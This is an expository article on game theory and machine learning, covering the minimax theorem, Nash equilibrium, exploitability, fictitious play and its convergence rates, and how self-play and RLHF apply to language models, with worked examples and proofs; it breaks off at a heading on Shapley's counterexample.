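# Nash equilibrium and self-play in machine learning, from the minimax theorem to language model alignment

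## Basic concepts: games, self-play and the training of language models

Self-play trains a computer program by having it compete against copies of itself and learn from the results. Game theory is the mathematics of situations where each participant's outcome depends on what the others do. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent, however skilled, can exploit an equilibrium strategy. Self-play is one way to look for such a strategy. Researchers used it in board games and poker before applying it to large language models, the programs that produce text in systems such as ChatGPT.

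Games can help train a learning program, which usually needs a score to improve. For a program that labels photographs, the score is the share of labels it gets right. Nobody has a formula for how good a way of playing Go is, but anyone who knows the rules can tell who won, so a program can learn from the results of games against itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes such games as closed training loops, in which the program generates its own experience. Similarly, there is no formula for the quality of a letter of condolence, but most people can say which of two letters they prefer, and that preference is much like the result of a match. Other games for language models need fewer human judgements. In the methods that *Search Self-play* (2025) reviews, one model takes several roles, such as setting problems and solving them, and the rules of the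 game determine how well it did in each role.

### Rock–paper–scissors

A mathematical game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that determines each player's payoff for every combination of actions. Rock–paper–scissors has two players with three actions each. If a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the following payoff matrix describes the whole game. Its entries are the payoffs of the player who chooses the row.

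| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The column player receives the same numbers with the sign reversed, so this is a zero-sum game. In many contests, each player's payoff is instead the probability of winning, such as 0.7 for one side and 0.3 for the other. These payoffs sum to one, but subtracting a half from each makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's incentives.

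A player may pick one action (a pure strategy) or choose at random according to fixed probabilities (a mixed strategy). If an opponent plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each, rock earns 0 on average, paper earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and scissors earns −0.4. Always playing paper is therefore the best response, meaning the strategy that earns the most against that particular opponent, but it loses every round to an opponent who notices and switches to scissors.

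In a Nash equilibrium each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. Rock–paper–scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each action with probability 1/3. If one player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, that player earns $p-s$ against rock, $s-r$ against paper and $r-p$ against scissors. These three numbers sum to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is negative, and an opponent can choose the action that produces it. All three are zero only when $r=p=s$.

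The uniform mixture guarantees a payoff of 0, and the other player can hold anyone to 0 by doing the same. That number is the value of the game: the payoff that the first player can guarantee and the second can hold them to. (Von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes that every finite two-player zero-sum game has one.) The value makes it possible to measure how far a strategy is from safe. Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, define the exploitability of a strategy as the value minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. For a row player who uses the probabilities $x$ in a game with payoff matrix $A$ and value $v^*$, this is

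$$\text{exploitability}(x) = v^* - \min_j \sum_i x_i A_{ij},$$

where $i$ runs over the player's own actions and $j$ over the opponent's. "Always rock" does worst against paper, where it earns −1, so its exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1. The uniform mixture earns 0 against everything and has exploitability 0. A player who chooses rock half the time and the other two a quarter each does worst against paper, at −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, and so has exploitability 0.25.

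Published exploitability figures may not be directly comparable, because the term has several definitions. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) defines it as the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response, also called the duality gap. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes half of that sum. If both players always choose rock in rock-paper-scissors, the first definition gives 2 and the second gives 1. Under all of these definitions, a value of zero means the players' strategies form an equilibrium.

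Low exploitability limits how much a player can expect to lose, but it does not maximize winnings. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) points out that against a rock-paper-scissors opponent who always plays rock, the equilibrium strategy earns 0 on average, while always playing paper earns 1. The equilibrium is the right strategy to aim for when the opponent is unknown or may adapt, but not when the goal is to win as much as possible from weak opponents.

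An equilibrium is much less useful outside zero-sum games. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs that Murphy uses, the only equilibrium has both players defect and get −3 each, although both would get −1 if they cooperated. In the "battle of the sexes", a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. Going to the opera together and going to the football together are both equilibria, but if one person follows the first and the other follows the second, they spend the evening apart. Two-player zero-sum games do not have this problem because, as Cloud and colleagues note, combining one player's half of one equilibrium with the other player's half of another always gives another equilibrium. In these games it therefore makes sense to speak of a single player's equilibrium strategy, which the player can compute beforehand and use against any opponent.

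### Training against oneself

A strategy for choosing among three actions fits in a table, but chess can be played in too many ways to list. In large games, a program therefore stores its strategy as a policy, a rule (nowadays usually a neural network) that takes the current situation and returns a probability for each available action. Programs commonly improve a policy by reinforcement learning, in which the program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely.

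Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. People also use the term for training two copies alongside each other. In a symmetric game, one network can play both sides. In Murphy's chess example, the program describes a position by the location of its own pieces and its opponent's, and swaps the two descriptions to move for the other side. The learner can then treat the opponent as part of the environment, like the board, and use ordinary reinforcement learning. Unlike an ordinary environment, this one changes whenever the policy does.

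That change is also the main attraction of the method. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain it with the Elo system, familiar from chess ratings, in which the probability that one player beats another depends only on the difference between their ratings:

$$P(\text{first beats second}) = \sigma(f_1 - f_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

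Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the players' ratings, on a suitable scale, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Between equal players the chance of winning is 50%, and one extra point of rating raises it to 73%. A player five points ahead wins 99.3% of games, and a sixth point raises that to 99.8%. Training against a much weaker opponent therefore gives the learner almost no feedback, because improvements barely change the results. A recent copy of the learner has a similar rating, which keeps games near the steep part of the curve, where small improvements change the win rate noticeably.

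A learner can beat its latest opponent and still be easy to beat. One that plays rock can be replaced by one that plays paper, then scissors, then rock again, in an endless cycle. Each version wins every game against its predecessor, yet each has an exploitability of 1. Balduzzi and colleagues attribute this problem to assuming transitivity, meaning that whatever beats the newest version also beats all the older ones. Elo-style ratings have this assumption built in.

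Exploitability is also hard to measure, because it requires a best response, which nobody can compute exactly in a large game. Researchers therefore commonly train a new opponent solely to beat the policy being tested. If that opponent falls short of a true best response, the estimate is too low, and the policy can look safer than it is.

### A language model as a policy

A language model fits this vocabulary without much strain. Given a prompt $x$, it produces a response $y$ as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it draws each one from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the probability of a whole response as a product:

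$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1}),$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens and $y_j$ is the $j$-th of them. So $\pi$ is a policy, the prompt is the situation and the response is the action. For a single exchange there is only one move, after which the reward arrives and the episode ends. The number of possible actions is enormous, though, and no one can write out a payoff matrix for them.

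The model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent, but it may not do what a user asks. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts with good responses, mostly written by people, and adjust the model to make those responses more probable by minimising the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the examples. The model learns to imitate the responses, so someone has to write a good answer to every training prompt, which is expensive. The examples also don't show the model how to tell a slightly better answer from a slightly worse one. Murphy remarks that people often find it easier to say which answer they prefer than to write a good one.

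### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, builds on that asymmetry. It starts from the fine-tuned model and has three steps.

The first step is to collect comparisons. One or more models produce two responses to a prompt, and a person picks the one they prefer. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology with a reason and a new date, while the other advises the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. The labeller prefers the first. This adds a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ to the data set, containing the prompt, the winning response and the losing response.

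Next comes a reward model, usually itself a language model with a modified last layer, which assigns a number $r(x,y)$ to a response. The labellers never supplied any numbers, so something has to connect scores with choices, and the standard connection is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big).$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person who sees prompt $x$ prefers response $y$ to response $y'$, and $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as before. This is the Elo formula with responses in place of chess players. One way to justify it is to assume that the labeller perceives each response's true score plus a random error and picks the response with the higher total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, this gives exactly the formula above. Only differences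 between scores matter, so adding 10 to every response's score changes no prediction. Because the model places all responses to a prompt on one scale, it cannot represent circular preferences.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the comparisons. A pair with equal scores contributes 0.69 to this loss. If the reward model puts the winner two points ahead the contribution falls to 0.13, and if it puts the loser two points ahead it rises to 2.13, so training pushes the scores towards agreement with the labellers.

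The last step is reinforcement learning with the fitted reward model in the place of the human. If the policy did nothing except maximise the score, it could drift towards responses that the reward model rates highly for bad reasons, since that model is only an estimate from a limited set of comparisons. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from where it started. The objective is

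$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution that prompts come from, $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, typically the model after supervised fine-tuning. The notation $y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$ means that the policy itself generates the response. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

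$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The positive number $\beta$ sets the price, and the whole second term is the KL penalty.

A small case shows the trade-off. Suppose there are two possible responses with rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and $\beta = 1$. Staying put scores 0.50. Always giving the better response earns the full reward of 1 but pays a penalty of 0.69, for a total of 0.31. The best compromise gives the better response 73% of the time and scores 0.62. With $\beta = 0.1$ the best policy gives it more than 99.9% of the time. In general, as Zeng and colleagues show, the optimum is

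$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimal policy is the reference policy with its probabilities tilted towards high reward, and a response to which the reference policy gives zero probability keeps zero probability whatever its score.

Computing $Z(x)$ would require summing over every possible response, so in practice developers approximate the optimum by sampling. A common algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which generates responses, scores them, estimates whether each token led to a better result than expected, and makes the better choices more likely. PPO limits how much any one update can gain by changing a token's probability, and the KL penalty restrains how far the policy moves over the whole of training. The reward model stays fixed throughout this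 last stage, so the policy is solving an optimisation problem and has no opponent.

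## From the minimax theorem to Nash equilibrium, 1928–1951

Rock–paper–scissors has a mixed strategy that breaks even on average against every opponent. In the early 1920s nobody knew whether every symmetric zero-sum game has one. The French mathematician Émile Borel raised the question in a series of notes between 1921 and 1927, and at first expected the answer to be no.

Borel asked whether a player could always choose probabilities that give an even chance of winning, whatever the opponent does. According to Kjeldsen's *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (2001), Borel showed in 1921 that this is possible when each player has three pure strategies, but thought it would not be for more. Two years later he found that it is also possible with five. He then guessed that the same was true for seven, but still expected it to be false for larger numbers. By 1926 he had no argument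 for that belief, and he left the question open.

John von Neumann, a Hungarian mathematician in his early twenties, proved that safe strategies exist in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies, symmetric or not. He presented the result at a seminar in Göttingen in December 1926 and published it in 1928.

### The theorem

A chess player makes dozens of decisions, and a poker player also depends on the cards. Von Neumann reduced such games to one choice per player by defining a strategy as a complete plan for every situation that could come up. Ville (2009), in *Game theory, duality, economic growth*, a memoir that first appeared in French in 1983, compares this to picking an instruction manual from a library before the match and following it exactly. Once both players have chosen their plans, only chance can affect the result, and von Neumann replaced the chance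 outcomes with their average. This gives a payoff matrix $A$ with a row for each of the first player's plans and a column for each of the second's. The matrix for chess would be enormous but finite, so the theorem applies to it.

If the row player mixes with probabilities $x$ and the column player with probabilities $y$, the row player's expected payoff is $x^\top A y = \sum_{i,j} x_i A_{ij} y_j$. The minimax theorem is the equation

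$$\max_x \min_y \, x^\top A y \;=\; \min_y \max_x \, x^\top A y .$$

On the left, the row player commits first, choosing the mixture with the best worst-case payoff, and the column player responds with whatever hurts the row player most. On the right, the column player commits first. The two sides are equal by the theorem, and their common value $v^*$ is called the value of the game. A player can therefore announce an optimal mixture without losing anything, as long as the action drawn from it stays secret.

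Half of the equation is easy to prove. Suppose that the row player has a mixture that earns at least $u$ against every strategy, and the column player has one that concedes at most $v$ against every strategy. If they play these mixtures against each other, the payoff is at least $u$ and at most $v$, so $u \le v$. The left side therefore never exceeds the right, which means that committing first is never an advantage. Ville calls the possible gap between the two sides "the last refuge of uncertainty". The hard part is to prove that there is no gap, so that committing first is never a disadvantage either.

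### A game with value 1/7

Take the following game, again with the row player's payoffs.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3 | −1 |
| **Row 2** | −2 | 1 |

If neither player randomises, the row player can guarantee only −1, by choosing row 1, and the column player can hold the row player to at most 1, by choosing column 2, which leaves a gap of 2 between the two values.

Now suppose the row player chooses row 1 with probability $p$. The expected payoff is $3p - 2(1-p) = 5p - 2$ against column 1 and $-p + (1-p) = 1 - 2p$ against column 2. The first rises with $p$ and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is highest when they are equal. This happens at $p = 3/7$, where both are 1/7. If $p$ is larger, the column player can hold the expected payoff below 1/7 by choosing column 2, and if $p$ is smaller, by choosing column 1.

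The column player's calculation is similar. If column 1 has probability $q$, row 1 earns $4q - 1$ and row 2 earns $1 - 3q$. Both earn 1/7 when $q = 2/7$, and at any other $q$ one of the rows earns more. So neither player can improve on 1/7, because the row player can secure that much and the column player can prevent anything above it.

Ville found a picture that explains why the two numbers agree. Plot the lines $5p-2$ and $1-2p$ against $p$, and the lower of the two at each point forms a gabled roof with its peak at height 1/7. A column player who mixes is averaging the two lines, and the weights 2/7 and 5/7 give

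$$\tfrac{2}{7}(5p-2) + \tfrac{5}{7}(1-2p) = \tfrac{1}{7},$$

a horizontal line balanced on the peak. The row player then earns 1/7 whatever $p$ is. With more strategies the lines become planes and the roof becomes a many-sided pyramid, but it is still possible to balance a level surface on top.

### Why the gap always closes

Von Neumann's 1928 proof was long and used the continuity of the payoffs rather than their linearity. The proof in his and the economist Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) is easier. It relies on the fact that a flat surface can separate a closed, bounded convex set from any point outside it. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points.

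Each column of $A$ is a point in a space with one coordinate per row. Let $C$ be the set of all weighted averages of these points and the unit points, which have a 1 in one coordinate and 0 elsewhere. Either the origin belongs to $C$ or it does not.

If it does, some weighted average of columns and unit points equals the origin. The unit points contribute only non-negative amounts, so the columns' contribution must be zero or negative in every coordinate. The columns cannot all have weight zero, because the unit points alone never average to the origin. Rescaling the column weights to sum to one therefore gives a mixed strategy that holds the row player's expected payoff to at most 0.

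If the origin lies outside $C$, a flat surface through the origin has all of $C$ strictly on one side. Let $w$ be the direction perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards $C$. Every unit point is on the positive side, so every coordinate of $w$ is positive, and rescaling $w$ so that its coordinates sum to 1 gives a mixed strategy for the row player. Every column is also on the positive side, so this strategy earns more than 0 against each column.

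So either the column player can hold the payoff to at most 0 or the row player can guarantee more than 0. Subtracting a number $t$ from every entry shows that the same is true with $t$ in place of 0. If the two sides of the minimax equation differed, neither player could do this for a $t$ strictly between them, so the two sides must be equal. In the example above, the origin is outside $C$ when $t = 0$, and $w = (3/7, 4/7)$ earns 1/7 against both columns. When $t = 1/7$, the origin lies on the segment between the two shifted columns, with weights 2/7 and 5/7.

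Linear programming, which maximises or minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, gives another proof. The row player's problem is to maximise $u$ subject to $\sum_i x_i A_{ij} \ge u$ for every column $j$, where the $x_i$ are non-negative and sum to one. The column player minimises $v$ subject to $\sum_j A_{ij} y_j \le v$ for every row $i$, with the same conditions on the $y_j$. These two problems are each other's duals, and the duality theorem of linear programming makes their optimal values equal. This is also a practical way to solve a game whose matrix is small enough to write down. (A later proof obtains the theorem from learning rules with low regret.)

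Deriving linear programming duality from the minimax theorem is less straightforward than textbooks suggest. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) describes the two theorems as equivalent, each following from the other by a simple reduction. In *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (2022), von Stengel points out a gap in the classic reduction by George Dantzig, a founder of linear programming. Dantzig turned a linear program into a symmetric game whose solution includes a number $t$. If $t$ is positive, dividing by it gives the answer to the program, but if $t$ is zero, the solution can be uninformative. Von Stengel fills this gap, though doing so takes substantial work. Deriving the minimax theorem from duality, which is the direction needed for games, does not have this gap.

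These connections, which look obvious now, led to a quarrel. In 1953 the mathematician Maurice Fréchet had Borel's notes translated into English, called Borel the initiator of game theory, and said that the minimax theorem followed easily from older results on linear inequalities. Von Neumann replied that he could see no theory of games without the theorem, and that Borel had not even guessed it was true. Kjeldsen's reading of the papers supports von Neumann on how hard the link was to see. Von Neumann did not mention linear inequalities in 1928, and in 1937 he still found the connection odd. Ville published the first algebraic proof of the theorem in 1938, and Morgenstern came across it by chance in a library while he and von Neumann were writing their book.

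### Nash's equilibrium for any number of players

The 1944 book treated games with more than two players mainly through coalitions: which groups would form, and how they would divide the proceeds. John Nash, then at Princeton, took the opposite case, in which everyone acts alone. Let $s$ be a list of mixed strategies, one for each of $n$ players, and let $p_i(s)$ be player $i$'s expected payoff. The list is an equilibrium if, for every player $i$,

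$$p_i(s) = \max_{r_i} \, p_i(s; r_i),$$

where $(s; r_i)$ is the same list with $r_i$ in place of player $i$'s strategy. It follows that a player gives positive probability only to actions that are best responses. In the game above, both rows earn 1/7 against the column player's mixture, so the row player has no reason to abandon either of them.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every finite game has an equilibrium. A list of strategies, one for each player, counters another list if each strategy in the first is a best response to the second. An equilibrium is a list that counters itself. The proof uses Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies to maps that send each point to a set of points. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, replaced this with a proof from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a closed, bounded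 convex set into itself leaves some point fixed.

The proof constructs such a map on the set of all strategy lists. For each player $i$ and each pure strategy $a$, compute how much the player would gain by switching to $a$ while the others stay put, counting losses as zero:

$$\varphi_{ia}(s) = \max\big(0,\; p_i(s; a) - p_i(s)\big).$$

Then shift probability towards the strategies that offer a gain. If $s_i(a)$ is the current probability of $a$, the new one is

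$$s_i'(a) = \frac{s_i(a) + \varphi_{ia}(s)}{1 + \sum_b \varphi_{ib}(s)}.$$

The new numbers are still probabilities, and they vary continuously with the old ones, so by Brouwer's theorem the map leaves some list $s$ unchanged. The pure strategies that player $i$ uses in $s$ cannot all earn more than their own average, so at least one of them has $\varphi = 0$. The map divides that strategy's probability by $1 + \sum_b \varphi_{ib}(s)$ and adds nothing to it. Since the probability stays the same, the sum must be zero, so player $i$ cannot gain by switching to any pure strategy. The same holds for every player, so $s$ is an equilibrium.

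The proof does not show how to find the equilibrium. If both players in the 1/7 game start at probabilities of one half, applying the map once moves the row player's probability of row 1 from 0.50 to 0.71, further from the equilibrium at 0.43. Computing an equilibrium of a general game is a hard problem, even with two players.

Nash solved one small game by hand, a three-player version of poker in which each hand is a single card, cards are either high or low, and all bets are the same size. It has only one equilibrium, worth −0.147 to the first player, −0.096 to the second and 0.243 to the third, so acting last is an advantage.

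For two-player zero-sum games, Nash's theorem and von Neumann's are equivalent. If $(x^*, y^*)$ is an equilibrium, then

$$\min_y \max_x x^\top A y \;\le\; \max_x x^\top A y^* \;=\; x^{*\top} A y^* \;=\; \min_y x^{*\top} A y \;\le\; \max_x \min_y x^\top A y .$$

The two equalities hold because each strategy is a best response to the other. The chain and the trivial inequality together imply that every term equals $v^*$. An equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game therefore guarantees its player the game's value.

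### What is lost outside zero-sum games

That chain also explains why, in a zero-sum game, one player's strategy from one equilibrium can be combined with the other player's strategy from another. If $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ are both equilibria, $x$ guarantees the row player at least $v^*$ and $y'$ limits the row player to at most $v^*$, so $x$ against $y'$ also gives a payoff of $v^*$ and neither player can gain by switching strategies. Nash called this property interchangeability, and he called a game solvable if it has this property. Many games do not, including one of his examples, which can describe two drivers who meet on a narrow road and must each pick a side. Each cell lists the row driver's payoff first, then the column driver's.

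| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **Right** | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

Both drivers choosing left is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing right. In a third equilibrium, each driver tosses a coin and expects (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5. The equilibria have different payoffs, so the game has no single value. As in the battle of the sexes, strategies taken from different equilibria do not form an equilibrium when combined. If one driver chooses left and the other right, they crash and get −10 each. Choosing left is therefore an equilibrium strategy that guarantees only −10. Tossing a coin gives the best guarantee, −4.5, but the equilibrium in which both drivers do so has the lowest payoff.

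Two programs trained separately by self-play could therefore each reach an equilibrium with copies of themselves and still fail when they play each other. In a two-player zero-sum game, the expected payoff would still be the value of the game.

A game with three or more players can have all three problems even when its payoffs sum to zero. For example, we can add to the driving game a bystander who makes no choices and receives whatever makes the payoffs sum to zero (−2 when the drivers agree and 20 when they crash). This doesn't change the drivers' incentives, so the problems remain.

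### Games without a value

Von Neumann's theorem applies when two players with opposed payoffs can randomise over a finite number of pure strategies. With infinitely many strategies, a game may have no value. Suppose two players each name a positive whole number, with the larger number winning 1 from the smaller and ties paying nothing. Any mixed strategy puts nearly all its probability below some finite number, and an opponent who names a bigger one wins almost every time. So the first player cannot guarantee more than −1, and by the same argument the second cannot hold the first below 1. This gap is as wide as the payoffs allow, and the game has no equilibrium. Holzman (2024), in *The minimax property in infinite two person win lose games*, proves that a win–lose game and all its subgames satisfy the minimax equation exactly when none of the subgames has the structure of the larger-number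 game.

Keeping the choices within a bounded range does not guarantee that a game has a value either. In a game that Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published in 1957, the players choose numbers $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1. The first player loses 1 if $y$ exceeds $x$ by less than a half, gets 0 if $y$ equals $x$ or $x + \tfrac12$, and wins 1 otherwise. The first player can guarantee no more than 1/3, while the second can hold the first only to 3/7, so the game has no value. This is possible because the payoff jumps. Glicksberg (1952) had already shown that a zero-sum game on such a range has a value if the payoff is continuous.

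The Sion–Wolfe game has no value, but rounding its choices to a grid produces a finite game, which must have one. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* therefore urges great care in using finite approximations to analyse infinite games, even zero-sum ones.

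## Learning an equilibrium by repeated play, from 1951

Linear programming solves a zero-sum game in one calculation, but it needs the whole payoff matrix. A simpler method is for two players to play repeatedly, each adjusting to how the other has played. George Brown turned this idea into an algorithm called fictitious play in a 1949 RAND Corporation report, *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, and published it in 1951. Fictitious play is an early ancestor of self-play, since one computer can make the moves for both sides.

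### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, each player assumes that the opponent draws every move from one fixed mixed strategy. The player estimates this strategy from the frequencies of the opponent's past moves and plays a best response to it. If $x(t)$ and $y(t)$ are the two players' frequencies over the first $t$ rounds, the next moves are

$$i_{t+1} \in \arg\max_i \,(A\,y(t))_i, \qquad j_{t+1} \in \arg\min_j \,(x(t)^\top A)_j .$$

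Neither player ever randomises. The mixed strategies are the frequencies $x(t)$ and $y(t)$, which build up over time.

Suppose two players of rock–paper–scissors both open with rock and break ties by preferring rock to paper and paper to scissors. The game is symmetric, so they make the same move in every round. In the table below, an action's score is the total it would have earned against the opponent's moves so far, and each player next plays the action with the highest score. The duality gap of the players' frequency mixtures is twice the highest score divided by the number of rounds.

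| Round | Both play | Times played (R, P, S) | Scores (R, P, S) | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | −3, 1, 2 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 3, 1 | −2, 0, 2 | 0.80 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 3, 2 | −1, −1, 2 | 0.67 |
| 7 | Scissors | 1, 3, 3 | 0, −2, 2 | 0.57 |
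| 8 | Scissors | 1, 3, 4 | 1, −3, 2 | 0.50 |
| 9 | Scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 2, −4, 2 | 0.44 |

*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the exact pattern: one rock, three papers, five scissors, seven rocks, and so on through the odd numbers. After 900 rounds each player has chosen rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times, and the gap is 0.044. The gap falls roughly as $4/(3\sqrt{t})$, so it takes about 18,000 rounds to reach 0.01. Only the average of the moves approaches the equilibrium, and the moves never settle down. Around round 900 each player makes the same move about 60 times in a row, so an opponent who noticed would win nearly every round.

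Brown's own version differs slightly from the one above. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown had the players move in turn, so the second could take the first's latest move into account. Brown mentioned simultaneous moves only as a minor variant, which later authors gradually adopted because it treats both players alike.

### Robinson's proof

Brown conjectured that the frequencies always lead to a solution of the game. Robinson (1951) proved this for every finite two-player zero-sum game in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*. Let $D(t)$ be the row player's highest total score minus the column player's lowest total loss, which equals $t$ times the duality gap. The proof shows that $D(t)/t$ tends to zero.

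The proof is by induction on the size of the matrix. If each player has only one action, $D$ is always zero. For a larger game, the proof assumes that the result holds for every smaller game obtained by deleting rows or columns. Then for any small $\varepsilon$, there is some number of rounds $t^*$ after which $D$ is below $\tfrac12\varepsilon t^*$ in all of these smaller games. The proof next divides the full game's history into blocks of $t^*$ rounds.

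In some blocks, at least one action is never a best response. Deleting it would not have changed any move, so the block is a stretch of fictitious play in a smaller game, and $D$ rises by less than $\tfrac12\varepsilon t^*$. (The smaller game may start from uneven scores, so Robinson proves the theorem for those as well.)

In each of the remaining blocks, every action is a best response at least once. When it is, its score equals the best score, and no score can change by more than $a$ per round, where $a$ is the largest absolute value of any payoff. All the scores are therefore still close together when the block ends, and Robinson shows that $D$ is then at most $4at^*$, however large it was before.

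Start counting at the end of the last block in which every action had its turn as a best response. From there $D$ rises by less than $\tfrac12\varepsilon$ per round on average, so

$$D(t) < 4at^* + \tfrac12 \varepsilon t,$$

which is at most $\varepsilon t$ once $t \ge 8at^*/\varepsilon$. If there is no such block, a similar bound holds from the first round. The duality gap therefore falls below any positive $\varepsilon$ and stays there.

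The proof gives only a weak bound on the speed of convergence, because each step of the induction multiplies the number of rounds needed. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, note that the proof implies a gap of order $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ after $t$ rounds in a game with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. If each player has ten actions, the exponent is $-1/18$, and halving the gap could take $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, times as many rounds.

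### How fast the gap closes

In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap is always of order $t^{-1/2}$, as in rock–paper–scissors. Halving the gap would then take only four times as many rounds, whatever the size of the game. There was some evidence for this, since many related learning methods achieve that rate and a continuous-time version of fictitious play achieves a faster one, of order $1/t$.

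Daskalakis and Pan disproved the strong form of the conjecture, which lets players break ties however they like. In their game, each player picks one of $n$ actions, and the row player wins 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. By choosing carefully among tied best responses, they made the gap shrink only as $t^{-1/n}$. They started with a slow run of the two-action game. For three actions, they set one action aside while the players went through a slow two-action run on the others, evened up the row player's counts, and repeated this with longer runs. They built the four-action run from three-action runs in the same way.

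This left the weak form, in which players break ties at random or by a fixed order. The lectures *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) still listed it as an open question. Daskalakis and Pan's simulations had suggested that fictitious play converges at Karlin's rate on the matching game with random tie-breaking. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, proved that it does so with a fixed order.

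Wang refuted it in 2025 with a game of ten actions per player in which ties occur only in the first round. One action only sets the starting scores. The other nine form three copies of rock–paper–scissors, and fictitious play stays in one copy for a long stretch before moving to the next. The payoffs between copies cancel the progress made in each, so every visit proceeds much as if play had restarted. After $k$ stretches, about $36k^3$ rounds have passed and the highest score is about $2k^2$. The gap is therefore proportional to $1/k$, or $t^{-1/3}$, and halving it takes eight times as many rounds. In Wang's simulation, the gap closely followed $0.36\,t^{-1/3}$.

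For every whole number $k \ge 2$, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, construct a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player in which the gap shrinks as $t^{-1/k}$, again with no ties after the opening move. No single power of $t$ therefore bounds the gap in all zero-sum games. With 76 actions, $k$ is 8 and halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds. Each game contains the previous one unchanged and adds actions that repeatedly reset its scores, so that a longer stretch of the same slow run can begin. They developed the construction with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini and verified the main theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Nobody knows how slowly the gap can shrink in games with a given number of actions, or which properties of a game ensure Karlin's rate.

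Even when the gap vanishes, the frequencies can keep drifting among equilibria instead of settling on one strategy if the game has many equilibria. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives examples where this happens under every tie-breaking rule.

### Shapley's counterexample

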